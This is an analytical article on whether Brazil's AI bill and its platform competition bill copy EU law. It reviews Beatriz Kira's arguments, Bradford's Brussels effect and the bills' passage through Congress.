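# Beatriz Kira on AI regulation in the Global South and the Brussels effect

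## What is the Brussels effect, and what has Beatriz Kira written about it?

Beatriz Kira is a Brazilian-trained legal scholar at the University of Sussex who studies how governments regulate digital technology. The European Union tends to legislate on digital matters early and in great detail, so other countries often have a European text to refer to when they write their own laws. Much of Kira's writing concerns this situation in the Global South, a loose name for the developing and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia. One question is whether a country such as Brazil is copying the EU when it drafts a law on artificial intelligence that shares many ideas with the EU's.

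Where Global South countries have decided to legislate on AI at all, the results are "almost copies" of the European approach, according to MediaWell's *The New Order of Global Tech Policy*. Kira disagrees, at least about Brazil, which she says adapts foreign rules to its own institutions and needs. The dispute is partly about facts, but it also comes from the phrase "Brussels effect", which people use for several processes that have little in common except that the EU is involved in some way.

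### How the Brussels effect works

The Brussels effect is the EU's ability to set rules for world markets without treaties or the cooperation of other states. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Suppose the EU adopts a strict rule for some product. A foreign manufacturer must obey the rule to sell in Europe, but it could still make a cheaper, less strictly regulated version for everyone else. If designing and producing two versions costs more than applying the strict rule everywhere, the firm will apply it everywhere. A customer in São Paulo then buys a product that follows European rules even though no Brazilian law requires it.

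In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said this happens only when five conditions all hold. The market has to be so large that firms can't afford to leave it. The government needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write and enforce rules. It also needs the political will to make those rules strict, which in Bradford's account the United States has mostly lacked since the early 1990s. The rules must also target something that can't move away. An investor can shift capital to a country with looser rules, but a company that sells to European consumers can't move them.

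Bradford thinks the fifth condition is the most important to her analysis. Production must be "non-divisible", meaning that a firm can't easily follow different rules in different places. Sometimes the obstacle is legal, since two multinationals can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes it is technical, as when engineers build privacy protections into the basic design of a service. Sometimes separate versions are possible, but the firm would lose the savings from producing at scale. Firms may also choose a single standard to protect their reputation, because they don't want to tell some customers that their interests count for less than a European's.

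At this stage, no other country has changed its law. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when other legislatures adopt EU-style rules. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) argues that exporting firms first adjust to the EU rule. Having paid to comply, they then have a reason to lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on domestic competitors who haven't had that expense. Bradford adds that this second step often doesn't happen, and that much of global business follows EU rules while other states keep their own.

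The standard example of both forms is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations may handle personal data. As examples of the de facto form, Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, names Apple and Google among the companies that adopted GDPR standards worldwide. For the de jure form, Crum cites California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's 2020 data protection law, which both drew on the GDPR.

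It is less clear that the GDPR spread in the order Bradford described. Legislatures copied large parts of it, but Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats this copying as separate from the behaviour of firms and denies that one caused the other. Crum mentions that governments wanted personal data to keep flowing to and from the EU, a motive that requires no corporate lobbying. Bradford herself allowed for more routes in the 2021 interview. EU rules are easy to imitate because they are precise and available in many languages, and a country with few specialist officials can in effect outsource regulation to a better-resourced agency.

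As a result, the term now has a narrow sense and a loose one. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, observes that people use it as shorthand for any EU influence on lawmaking elsewhere. Someone who says that a Brazilian law is not a case of the Brussels effect could therefore mean that lobbying by EU-compliant multinationals did not produce the law, or that European law had no influence on it. The first claim is fairly easy to believe, but the second is much harder.

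### Other routes, and why wording is weak evidence

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that lawmakers copy from one legal system into another. It may be the last step of a de jure Brussels effect, but it can also happen without market pressure, as when a ministry copies a foreign statute because its officials admire it. The de facto effect involves no transplant, since only the conduct of firms changes.

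Regulatory diffusion, the broadest of these terms, covers the spread of regulatory ideas between countries by any route, including market pressure, imitation, learning and treaties. For example, the EU took part as a bloc in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, with the stated aim of keeping the treaty in line with its own AI law. It also trains foreign regulators and writes digital clauses into trade agreements. Crum prefers a model in which influence runs in every direction. Under "experimentalist governance", a theory by political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, governments facing the same uncertain problem, including the EU, watch one another's attempts and borrow selectively.

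The EU's AI law applies to a company in Brazil or India if people in the EU use the output of its system. This gives the company a duty under European law without changing Brazilian or Indian law, so it isn't diffusion, although it looks similar.

Two AI laws may define an "AI system" in nearly the same words because firms lobbied for the wording, because the later drafters copied the earlier law, or because both sets of drafters used a third text. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes a definition of AI systems, and Almada notes that the EU's law incorporates it. Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, find that Brazil's AI bill draws on the same definition. We would therefore expect the EU and Brazilian definitions to match even if Brazil's drafters had never read the European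 text.

Differences in wording prove just as little about the EU's influence. Courts outside Europe sometimes treat judgments of the European Court of Justice as persuasive, and lawyers who trained in Europe bring its legal concepts home. A country's law can look nothing like the EU's and still follow the EU's approach to AI, by sorting uses into tiers of risk and relying on technical standards. A country can also copy the EU's text closely and then lack the staff to apply it.

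A law's history would be better evidence than a side-by-side comparison of two finished texts, which is how most claims about copying begin. The comparison leaves out whether firms had already changed their products before legislators acted, who lobbied for what, which foreign models the drafters studied, and what they rejected.

### The EU AI Act and the limits of its spread

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act takes a risk-based approach, so duties grow with the danger a system poses. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, explains its design as a form of product safety law, which treats AI as a product that must meet certain conditions before providers put it on the European market. The Act bans a few uses outright, including subliminal manipulation of people's behaviour. For high-risk uses, it sets technical requirements for the companies that develop the systems,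 duties for the organisations that use them, and monitoring after sale. The European Commission expects 5 to 15% of AI systems to fall into this group. Some other kinds of system are subject to transparency duties. For instance, the Act requires labels on deepfakes, as Kira noted on Verfassungsblog in *Deepfakes, the Weaponisation of AI Against Women and Possible Solutions* (2024). Providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different ends, must have a copyright policy and disclose information about the model. Providers of the most capable ones must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, when, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), many countries were moving away from hard regulation of AI.

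The EU wrote the Act partly to set a global standard, and early forecasts were encouraging. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for large US technology companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk. Almada expects the Act to matter abroad but to spread less than the GDPR did, for two main reasons.

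The EU's AI Act depends on institutions that other countries don't have. Its requirements are abstract, and much of their practical content comes from technical standards written by European standards bodies. National authorities in 27 member states can demand information from companies, fine them and take products off the market, while an AI Office inside the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. A government that copied the Act's 113 articles and 13 annexes would get the duties without the institutions that define and enforce them.

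A lack of expertise can also be a reason to copy the EU, which weakens this argument. Almada concedes that a country with few specialists might adopt the EU's approach to free-ride on the work of EU enforcers, much as Bradford suggested for earlier laws. If both points are right, the regulators with the fewest resources would be the most tempted to copy the EU's text, even though they would be the least able to apply it. Lack of expertise would then limit the spread of effective regulation more than the spread of statutes.

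Almada's other reason is that the Act contains political compromises that make sense mainly in Europe. Member states have given the EU wide powers over the single market and much narrower ones elsewhere, which pushed the AI Act towards product regulation, although the Commission's own expert group had recommended an approach based on principles and rights. France and Germany later feared that rules on general-purpose models would hurt their start-ups, and the dispute nearly stopped the law from passing before negotiators compromised. The list of high-risk uses also reflects political judgment rather than any particular method of measuring risk. A country with a different constitution, and without those start-ups to protect, has little reason to copy the results. Brazil's AI bill and the Council of Europe's convention both put more emphasis on individual rights, so a country looking for a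 model has other options.

The compromises also weaken firms' incentive to follow the EU's rules worldwide. A single global standard saves money only if complying with the EU's rules also satisfies everyone else's. Almada and the legal scholar Anca Radu suggest that the Act isn't especially strict outside the high-risk category, so a company that complied with it might still fall short of the rules taking shape in Brazil or South Korea. This casts doubt on whether the Act meets the strictness condition in Bradford's theory. It's also uncertain whether the Act meets the non-divisibility condition, since firms that find it cumbersome may be able to offer a different product in Europe, or may lobby other governments against European-style rules.

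The published version of Almada's chapter, *The EU AI Act in a global perspective* (2026), gives geopolitics more weight among the obstacles and concludes that for most countries copying the Act may be "neither necessary nor sufficient" to address local concerns. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that the Act has had little global impact so far. This supports Almada, though it is stronger evidence about legislatures than about companies, whose internal standards are harder to observe. There are also counterexamples, such as Colorado's AI law, in which American lawyers cited by Almada see EU influence. The GDPR comparison seems sound for predicting how many countries will follow the Act closely, but it can't establish where any one country's law came from.

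### Kira's career and writings

Kira is an assistant professor in law at Sussex and a research fellow at University College London's Digital Speech Lab, according to ProMarket's author page *Beatriz Kira*. She has a doctorate in economic law from the University of São Paulo and a master's degree in the social science of the internet from Oxford. According to an older University of Oxford profile, *Dr Beatriz Kira*, she was enrolled with the Brazilian Bar and had consulted for CADE, Brazil's competition authority. She has also advised Brazil's Ministry of Finance on competition in digital markets, and the ministry did the preparatory work for a competition bill that she defends.

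She has written little on AI itself. Her one direct statement on AI and the Brussels effect is a commentary of only a few pages, written with Laura Schertel Mendes. It dates from December 2023, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act and a year before Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill. Her other work on AI deals with sexual deepfakes. In the Verfassungsblog essay, she argues that the law should require developers of generative AI to stop their tools from producing such images. Most of that argument is about the United Kingdom, as is the related talk summarised by Kossowska (2024) in *Sussex AI Seminar X Beatriz Kira*.

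Kira makes her fuller arguments about borrowing from abroad in other fields. On competition, she has defended Bill 4675/2025 in ProMarket. The bill would regulate the largest digital platforms, and she presents it as an alternative to the EU's model. Her research on platforms is about how companies moderate what users post. *Decentralising platform regulation* (Kira, 2025) compares the EU's Digital Services Act with a Brazilian platform bill. A project described in the University of Sussex's *Duty of care and platform regulation* examines, in Brazil and the UK, a legal duty on platforms to assess and reduce foreseeable harm. Her study of digital trade covers international rule-making.

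Most of this work is about Brazil, usually compared with the EU or the UK. Brazil is unusual in the Global South because it is a large middle-income country with an experienced competition authority, so Kira's findings may not hold for smaller states with less bargaining power and fewer regulators. Her claims about competition law don't necessarily apply to AI either. A competition bill can give an existing authority more powers, whereas legislators writing a general AI law have to decide who will supervise a technology used by hospitals, banks, schools and the police.

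## Does Brazil's AI bill copy the EU AI Act?

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Thirteen days later, Mendes and Kira argued that Brazil's AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, was neither a legal transplant nor a mere reflection of the Brussels effect. They concede that the two texts have much in common. Both use the OECD's definition of an AI system and take a risk-based approach, with similar lists of high-risk uses. Both also ban some practices outright, such as social scoring, in which a government scores people on their behaviour and uses the result to decide which services they get.

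Mendes and Kira argue that Brazil's bill differs from the EU AI Act because it gives people rights against those who use AI on them, and lets them enforce those rights before regulators and courts. Anyone dealing with an AI system would be entitled to basic information about it. If the system's decision had legal effects or a significant impact, the person could also contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Mendes and Kira call this "informational due process", meaning that a person facing an automated decision should get a fair chance to answer it. They say the same approach explains why the bill has civil liability rules, which determine who pays when an AI system causes harm and cover both the system's supplier and the organisation that operates it.

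Mendes and Kira tie these rights to inequality in Brazil, where Black women have the lowest incomes and police violence falls disproportionately on Black people. They report that 90% of the people police arrested using facial recognition in 2019 were Black. Without knowing how many of the arrests were mistaken, we can't tell whether this figure reflects errors in the software or police decisions about where to point the cameras. But it suggests that most of the people harmed by errors would be Black.

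They also point out that the AI Act relies on other European laws. The EU left social media recommendation systems off its high-risk list because its platform law, the Digital Services Act, already dealt with their risks. Brazil had no such law, and its own platform bill had stalled. If Brazil had copied the EU's list, neither an AI law nor a platform law would have covered those systems.

Mendes was rapporteur of the commission of jurists that drafted the bill, so she was not a neutral observer. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) describe the later Senate text in detail in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, but they have a stake in the bill too, because their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the jurists' draft and campaigned for the bill.

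### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's Congress had AI bills before Bill 2338. According to The Brazilian Report, senators worried that an earlier proposal was moving too fast and was too weak, so the Senate asked a commission of legal experts to write a replacement. The commission started work in February 2022 under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, and delivered its draft that December. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

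The Brussels effect in its narrow sense depends on lobbying by firms that already comply with an EU rule. The jurists finished a year before the EU agreed on its AI Act, so no company had yet had to comply with it. Brazilian businesses were also mostly lobbying against EU-style rules. Zanatta and Rielli recall that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector wanted a law of general principles with no risk tiers. Lobbying by compliant firms therefore doesn't explain the draft, although the jurists could still have copied the EU's proposal directly.

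In December 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes presented a much weaker version. It dropped the chapters on individual rights and governance. It also removed algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company studies how its system could harm people and what it can do about it. Mendes and Kira called this version a setback and were especially surprised that it removed the assessments, which they consider the foundation of any risk-based law.

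The Senate didn't adopt Pontes's approach. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, kept the jurists' basic structure and spent 2024 negotiating its contents. At the request of the National Confederation of Industry, he removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Artists, including the musician Caetano Veloso and the actor Fernanda Torres, campaigned successfully for copyright rules. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, and the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four senators who voted against it.

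The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025. A special committee there held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The government added a companion bill to create the system of regulators that would enforce the law (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, 2026). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote pending talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The two houses have reason to talk because the Senate must consider any changes the Chamber makes. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing a report on the bill, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By July, the vote had been delayed until after the October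 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero described its copyright rules in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). No report of a Chamber vote had appeared by early December 2026.

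The bill's prospects may get worse when a new Congress takes office in February 2027. The right-wing Liberal Party won 121 seats in the Chamber and 28 in the Senate. Fleck and Martins (2026), writing about the competition bill in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, expect any regulation of technology to become extremely hard to pass, which would include the AI bill. Party membership is an imperfect guide, though, since Gomes, who steered the AI bill through the Senate, belongs to the Liberal Party.

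### What the Senate kept

The individual rights that Mendes and Kira praised survived, but the most useful ones now apply to fewer systems. *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*, an English translation of the 2023 draft by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados, shows that Articles 5 and 8 let a person affected by any AI system request an explanation of its decision. The answer was due within 15 days, which could be extended once by another 15. People could also contest a decision, or ask for human review of it, if it had legal effects or significantly affected their interests.

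Under the Senate's text, everyone keeps the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination. The rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review apply only to high-risk systems. The 15-day deadline is now a "reasonable" time that a regulator will define later. According to Pita, in *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation for the federal government, the regulator may give small companies more leeway.

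The 2023 draft also required suppliers to assess the risk level of every system before release. DataGuidance reports that the Senate kept this requirement only for generative and general-purpose systems. This could weaken the remaining rights in practice, because a company that has never classified its software may not realise, or may deny, that it owes anyone an explanation.

Impact assessments for high-risk systems and rules on civil liability remained in the bill. The 2023 draft had made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault. For other systems, it presumed fault unless the company could show otherwise. Zanatta and Rielli confirm that the Senate kept liability rules but don't say whether it kept these two, so victims may not have the same protection as before.

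The Senate's text only partly addresses Mendes and Kira's concern about facial recognition and arrests. It bans real-time biometric identification in public places, but with large exceptions. Police could use it in criminal investigations with a judge's approval, to find missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to execute arrest warrants. The 2023 draft had no separate exception for warrants and would have allowed such surveillance only after Congress passed a specific law on it. Searching crowds for people with outstanding warrants seems likely to lead to more of the arrests that worried Mendes and Kira. Data Privacy Brasil opposed these systems throughout 2024.

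The Senate also left social media algorithms off the high-risk list. A new Article 77 leaves rules on AI for content moderation and recommendation to separate legislation. Brazil's list now resembles the EU's on this point, but the EU could rely on its platform law, while the Senate deferred to a law Congress hadn't passed. Gomes justified related cuts by citing freedom of expression. The similarity therefore resulted from a domestic dispute, and it created the gap that Mendes and Kira had warned about.

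### Comparing the bill with the final EU law

The contrast over individual rights is weaker than Mendes and Kira suggested. It holds for the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which gave affected people no right to complain or to get an explanation, but the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 includes both. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of most kinds of high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. Brazil's Senate also narrowed the gap by limiting the bill's right to an explanation to high-risk systems.

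Brazil's bill still goes further by letting people contest a decision and have a human review it, which the AI Act doesn't provide. This part of the bill looks least like the AI Act, but it closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means and obtain human intervention. Among the arguments that Pita, one of the bill's defenders in government, makes for it are fines of €2.6 million and €5 million that Italy's data protection authority imposed on a delivery company in the Glovo group. The company had used an algorithm to remove riders from its platform without explaining the decisions or letting riders have them reviewed.

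In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, which is little help to someone unfairly refused a job by an algorithm. If Brazil's final law keeps a strong liability chapter, Brazil and the EU will differ more on liability than they did when Mendes and Kira wrote.

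A newer difference between the bill and the AI Act concerns copyright. The Senate's text requires AI developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, respect some objections from rights holders and pay them for the use of their works. The AI Act also requires a summary, but not payment. Brazilian artists won the payment rule in 2024. It supports the claim that Brazil is developing its own approach, although Mendes and Kira did not use it in their argument.

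The similarities in the high-risk list are much harder to explain without copying. Article 17 of the 2023 draft includes software that lets police search large sets of data to "identify unknown patterns or discover hidden relationships in the data". The Commission's 2021 proposal described crime analytics in almost the same words. A shared OECD definition can't account for this, and two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have come up with the phrase independently. EU legislators later removed the category from their own law, while Brazil's Senate kept a version of it.

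The jurists evidently worked from the European draft, but Brazil didn't update its bill every time the EU changed its own. The jurists also listed self-driving vehicles and medical uses separately as high-risk, whereas the EU deals with these mainly through product safety law. The Senate's list, as Zanatta and Rielli reproduce it, no longer has a separate entry for credit scoring, which the EU still treats as high-risk. Elsewhere, Brazil moved closer to the EU. The 2023 draft classed software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime as high-risk. By the end of 2024, after the EU had agreed to ban some of these systems, the Senate's text banned such predictions when they were based on personality traits or past behaviour. The order of events is consistent with European influence, though Brazilian campaigners had their own reasons to want a ban.

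Much of the bill's high-risk list can therefore fairly be called a copy of the EU AI Act's, though the bill as a whole cannot. Mendes and Kira are right that Brazil's text gives more weight to individual rights, but they understate how specific the borrowing was.

### A rejected job applicant

Both the Brazilian bill and the EU Act class recruitment software as high-risk. Such software could reject a 57-year-old woman for a tutoring job because of her age, without telling her why. Pita mentions a similar case in the United States, where iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over a tool that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

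Under the Senate's text, she could demand:

- information that she was dealing with an automated system, and the correction of unlawful discriminatory bias (Article 5);
- an explanation of the decision, a chance to contest it, and review by a human (Article 6);
- an explanation that is free, in simple language and within a reasonable time (Article 7).

Under the EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply, she could expect:

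- notice from the employer that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make the decision (Article 26(11));
- a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86);
- a route to complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85).

Either explanation might reveal the age limit, and she could then sue under ordinary discrimination law. The laws differ more if she only wants someone to read her application. In Brazil, she could ask the employer for that directly. In the EU, her complaint under Article 85 might lead to an investigation of the software, but it wouldn't entitle her to a new decision. She would need the GDPR for that, and the employer might reply that a recruiter made the final choice, so the decision wasn't solely automated. This defence has been weaker since December 2023, when the EU's top court held that a credit score can itself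 count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Brazil's bill avoids much of this argument because its rights cover a system's recommendations and predictions as well as its decisions.

In Brazil, the applicant might still be disappointed, because the employer could withhold parts of the explanation as trade secrets and the bill makes all three Article 6 rights depend on the "state of the art" in technology. She also can't use these articles yet, because the bill isn't law. Brazil's existing data protection law lets her request a review of a solely automated decision, but it doesn't guarantee that a human will do the reviewing, because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019. Human review would therefore be a real gain for her, wherever the idea came from.

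### Imitation, imposition and the Texas alternative

Some readers saw the bill as a copy of European law from the start. Privacy Security Academy's *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the original bill as "largely inspired by European legislation", and the bill's high-risk list supports this. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, made a more political charge in January 2026, calling the export of EU rules regulatory imperialism.

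The bill's history is hard to reconcile with the charge of "imperialism", which implies that the EU imposed something on Brazil. Brazil's Senate commissioned the draft, and Brazilian industry, artists and senators then spent a year fighting over it, removing worker protections and adding payments for artists without needing EU approval. The charge is stronger as a warning about unexamined borrowing. A category that European officials wrote for European police ended up in the Brazilian bill and stayed there after the EU had dropped it. Brazil accepted the category voluntarily, but that doesn't show that it suits the country.

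Pita answers a related worry, that European-style rules would hold back Brazilian technology companies. The presentation cites Bradford's argument that Europe's innovation problems come from its fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent. If Bradford is right, Europe's weaker technology sector is poor evidence against the bill, but that doesn't prove the bill's own costs are small. Jornal Empresas e Negócios warned in May 2026 that a law promising predictability could create uncertainty instead, which could happen even if the law borrowed nothing from Europe.

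Bioni, Mendes and Almeida argued in July 2025 that Brazil should copy neither Europe nor Texas, which had just passed a much lighter AI law. Two of the three, including Bioni, a co-director of Data Privacy Brasil, had worked on the jurists' draft they were defending. Their advice against adopting either model whole is reasonable, but their position is too even-handed as a description of the bill, which took its risk tiers and much of its high-risk list from Europe. The Senate also rejected the Pontes text, which would have taken Brazil closer to the lighter approach.

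## How are foreign rules fitted to Brazil's institutions and development needs?

Kira's fullest account of how Brazil adapts foreign rules is her ProMarket article on Bill 4675/2025, the platform competition bill that the government sent to Congress in September 2025. She presents the bill as a way to avoid both submitting to American companies and simply copying European law. She says her views are her own, but the article discloses her consulting work for the Ministry of Finance, so she isn't a detached judge of the bill.

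### From the "Brazilian DMA" to Bill 4675/2025

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 imposes a common list of duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. That year, a Brazilian deputy introduced Bill 2768/2022, which followed the European law so closely that people called it the "Brazilian DMA". According to TeleSíntese's *Cade substitui Anatel em proposta de regulação da concorrência entre plataformas digitais* (2026), the bill would have put platforms under Anatel, the telecommunications regulator.

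The Ministry of Finance started again with a public consultation in 2024. It drew 298 submissions from 72 participants, according to *Digital Overreach*, a 2026 paper in which the International Center for Law and Economics opposes the new bill. The ministry also compared more than ten jurisdictions. Kira says the resulting bill draws less on the DMA than on three other laws. Germany's Section 19a lets the national competition authority impose rules of conduct on companies that are important across many markets. The United Kingdom's 2024 law combines a minimum revenue threshold with an assessment of each company's market position, and Japan's law covers smartphone ecosystems.

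Brazil's choice among the three models is good evidence that it wasn't simply following Brussels. It does little to show that the bill is homegrown, because all three models are foreign and Germany belongs to the EU. The choice fits Crum's account of selective borrowing.

Even the "Brazilian DMA" has since lost much of its European design. In July 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies rewrote it, replacing Anatel with CADE. Under the new version, business users and rival platforms could complain to CADE, which would investigate the specific conduct.

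### How CADE would regulate a platform

Bill 4675/2025 would amend Brazil's existing competition law and create a digital markets unit inside CADE. The unit would cover companies that earn more than R$50 billion (about US$10 billion) a year worldwide or more than R$5 billion in Brazil. Meeting either threshold would not by itself create any duties. The unit would first investigate the sources of the company's power, such as control of important data, ownership of several linked services, or network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join it. It could then propose designating the whole corporate group as "systemically relevant", and CADE's Tribunal, a panel of commissioners, would decide.

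The unit would also propose obligations for each designated company, which the Tribunal would again have to approve. If a search company also runs a shopping site, CADE might order it to publish its ranking criteria or forbid it to favour its own site in the results (self-preferencing). A messaging company might have to let users take their data elsewhere or exchange messages with people on rival services.

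Kira contrasts this with the DMA, which she says designates gatekeepers automatically once they pass numerical thresholds. This slightly overstates the difference, because a company can contest its designation, and Apple persuaded the European Commission not to designate iMessage. But the DMA requires a company that meets the thresholds to show why it should not be designated, whereas in Brazil the burden of justifying designation would fall on CADE.

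The obligations themselves are much closer to the EU's. The DMA also restricts self-preferencing and the use of business customers' data against them, and it requires data portability and interoperability, the ability of different services to work together. Brazil's drafters kept much of the EU's list of suspect conduct but changed the procedure for applying it. The AI bill similarly copies some elements and adapts others.

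### Why Kira thinks the design suits Brazil

Brazil already has a capable competition authority, CADE, so Congress can give it new powers without creating another regulator. CADE separates the officials who investigate a company from the commissioners who decide the case, and the proposed digital markets unit would work within the same system.

Kira's main evidence that CADE's present powers are too weak is its investigation of Google Shopping. The EU had fined Google for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. CADE spent more than five years on its own case, and the commissioners then split evenly. CADE's president broke the tie in Google's favour, on the grounds that there was too little evidence of harm in Brazil. Five years is a long time in a digital market, and a rival could easily go out of business while waiting. The tie is weaker evidence than the delay, since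 the commissioners who sided with Google may have been right about the harm.

Kira also appeals to the 1988 Constitution, which requires the state to repress abuses of economic power and commits it to free competition, consumer protection and reducing inequality. She sees the bill as a revival of this tradition, which she admits has been dormant. The Constitution gives the bill a legal basis, but it doesn't explain why the government preferred this design, since it was already in force when a deputy proposed the "Brazilian DMA".

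Kira argues that a few dominant platforms hold back Brazilian innovation and productivity. Brazil has 19 start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, more than any other country in Latin America, but they are modest by global standards. If CADE opened up the platforms, small businesses and local technology companies would have more room to grow. This is plausible, though Kira doesn't estimate the gain, and foreign rivals might take much of the new business. The revenue floors don't distinguish between foreign and Latin American companies. Mercado Livre, the region's largest online retailer, told the ministry that existing enforcement was insufficient, but it is big enough that CADE could regulate it too.

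### Is the bill a European import?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks Brazil is following Europe uncritically. ITIF's *The Brussels Effect Comes to Brasília* argues that current law can correct any failures in Brazil's digital markets. It also says that practices such as self-preferencing and bundling often benefit consumers.

ITIF objects both that the bill would give CADE too much discretion and that it would replicate Europe's "rigid, one-size-fits-all model". These complaints are difficult to reconcile. ITIF reads the listed obligations as automatic prohibitions, whereas ICLE, which is just as hostile to the bill, describes them as a menu that CADE could choose from. ITIF's better objection is that a designation would last ten years with no mechanism for early review. Kira's article doesn't address this rule, which fits poorly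 with her praise for the bill's flexibility.

ICLE mainly argues that CADE can already get the results the bill promises. In December 2025 Apple agreed to allow rival app stores and payment systems on iPhones in Brazil. Google agreed to stop requiring phone makers to preinstall apps such as Google Search and Chrome to get access to its Play Store. These substantial concessions weaken Kira's claim that existing law can't deal with platforms.

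However, both cases ended in settlements, and ICLE acknowledges that CADE has never found a platform guilty of the kinds of conduct the bill would regulate. ICLE concludes that Brazil hasn't demonstrated a problem, but the same record could mean that current law makes abuse too hard to prove. We can't tell from the settlements which explanation is right, because CADE never had to rule on the evidence.

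The de facto Brussels effect that Bradford described didn't occur with Apple's app store rules, because the company could easily offer different versions in different places. Apple opened iPhones to rival app stores in the EU in 2024, as the DMA required, but kept them closed in Brazil until a Brazilian authority negotiated the change in a settlement.

ICLE also has doubts about enforcement capacity. It cites Brazil's rank of 78th out of 143 countries on a rule-of-law index. That is weak evidence about CADE, which ICLE calls one of the world's most respected competition authorities. Its concern about money is more serious, because the Ministry of Finance has said it would create the digital markets unit by reorganising CADE, without additional funding. ICLE reports that even the European Commission had filled only 19 of 80 planned posts for enforcing the DMA.

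The flexibility that Kira values in the bill probably also makes it expensive to enforce, because tailored obligations need more staff per company than a uniform list does. CADE would have to understand each company's business well enough to choose a remedy and predict its effects. ICLE cites research by Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi, who found that after Google removed links to its maps from European search pages, map-related searches rose by more than 21% but competing map services gained no traffic. CADE would be free not to impose such a rule, but it would need economists and engineers who could foresee the problem.

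### What the Chamber passed

The Chamber of Deputies passed Bill 4675/2025 on 3 December 2026 by 311 votes to 160, according to SOT's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026). The bill now goes to the Senate. In July its rapporteur, Aliel Machado, narrowed the range of companies it covers and loosened some obligations to reduce opposition from business, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Relator restringe empresas alvo de projeto do governo para estimular concorrência digital* (2026).

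The text that passed is narrower than the original in at least one important way. ITIF said the first version required a company to have just one "systemic" trait, such as strong network effects, and feared that CADE could designate dozens of firms. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* lists six traits and says a company must have all of them. The revenue floors stayed the same. Machado also added an advisory council of academics and non-governmental organisations.

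The design that Kira defended otherwise survived some direct challenges. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* records that deputies rejected amendments that would have:

- let CADE designate a company only after convicting it of an offence;
- applied the designation to one company instead of its whole group;
- given Congress the final say over designations;
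- prevented CADE from imposing obligations that the bill doesn't list.

Deputies also refused to ban companies from charging for interoperability that CADE might order. The DMA requires some interoperability to be free, so Brazil's text is less strict on this point.

Brazil's bill resembles the EU's law in letting a regulator impose duties before it has proved any abuse, but calling the bill European leaves out CADE's part in deciding which companies to regulate and how. Brazilian journalists still describe it that way. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara aprova projeto dos mercados digitais para regular big techs* (2026) calls its model similar to the EU's, and Machado da Costa (2026) wrote in *Cade digital* that the Chamber was trying to import a European model.

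### Lessons from the WhatsApp case

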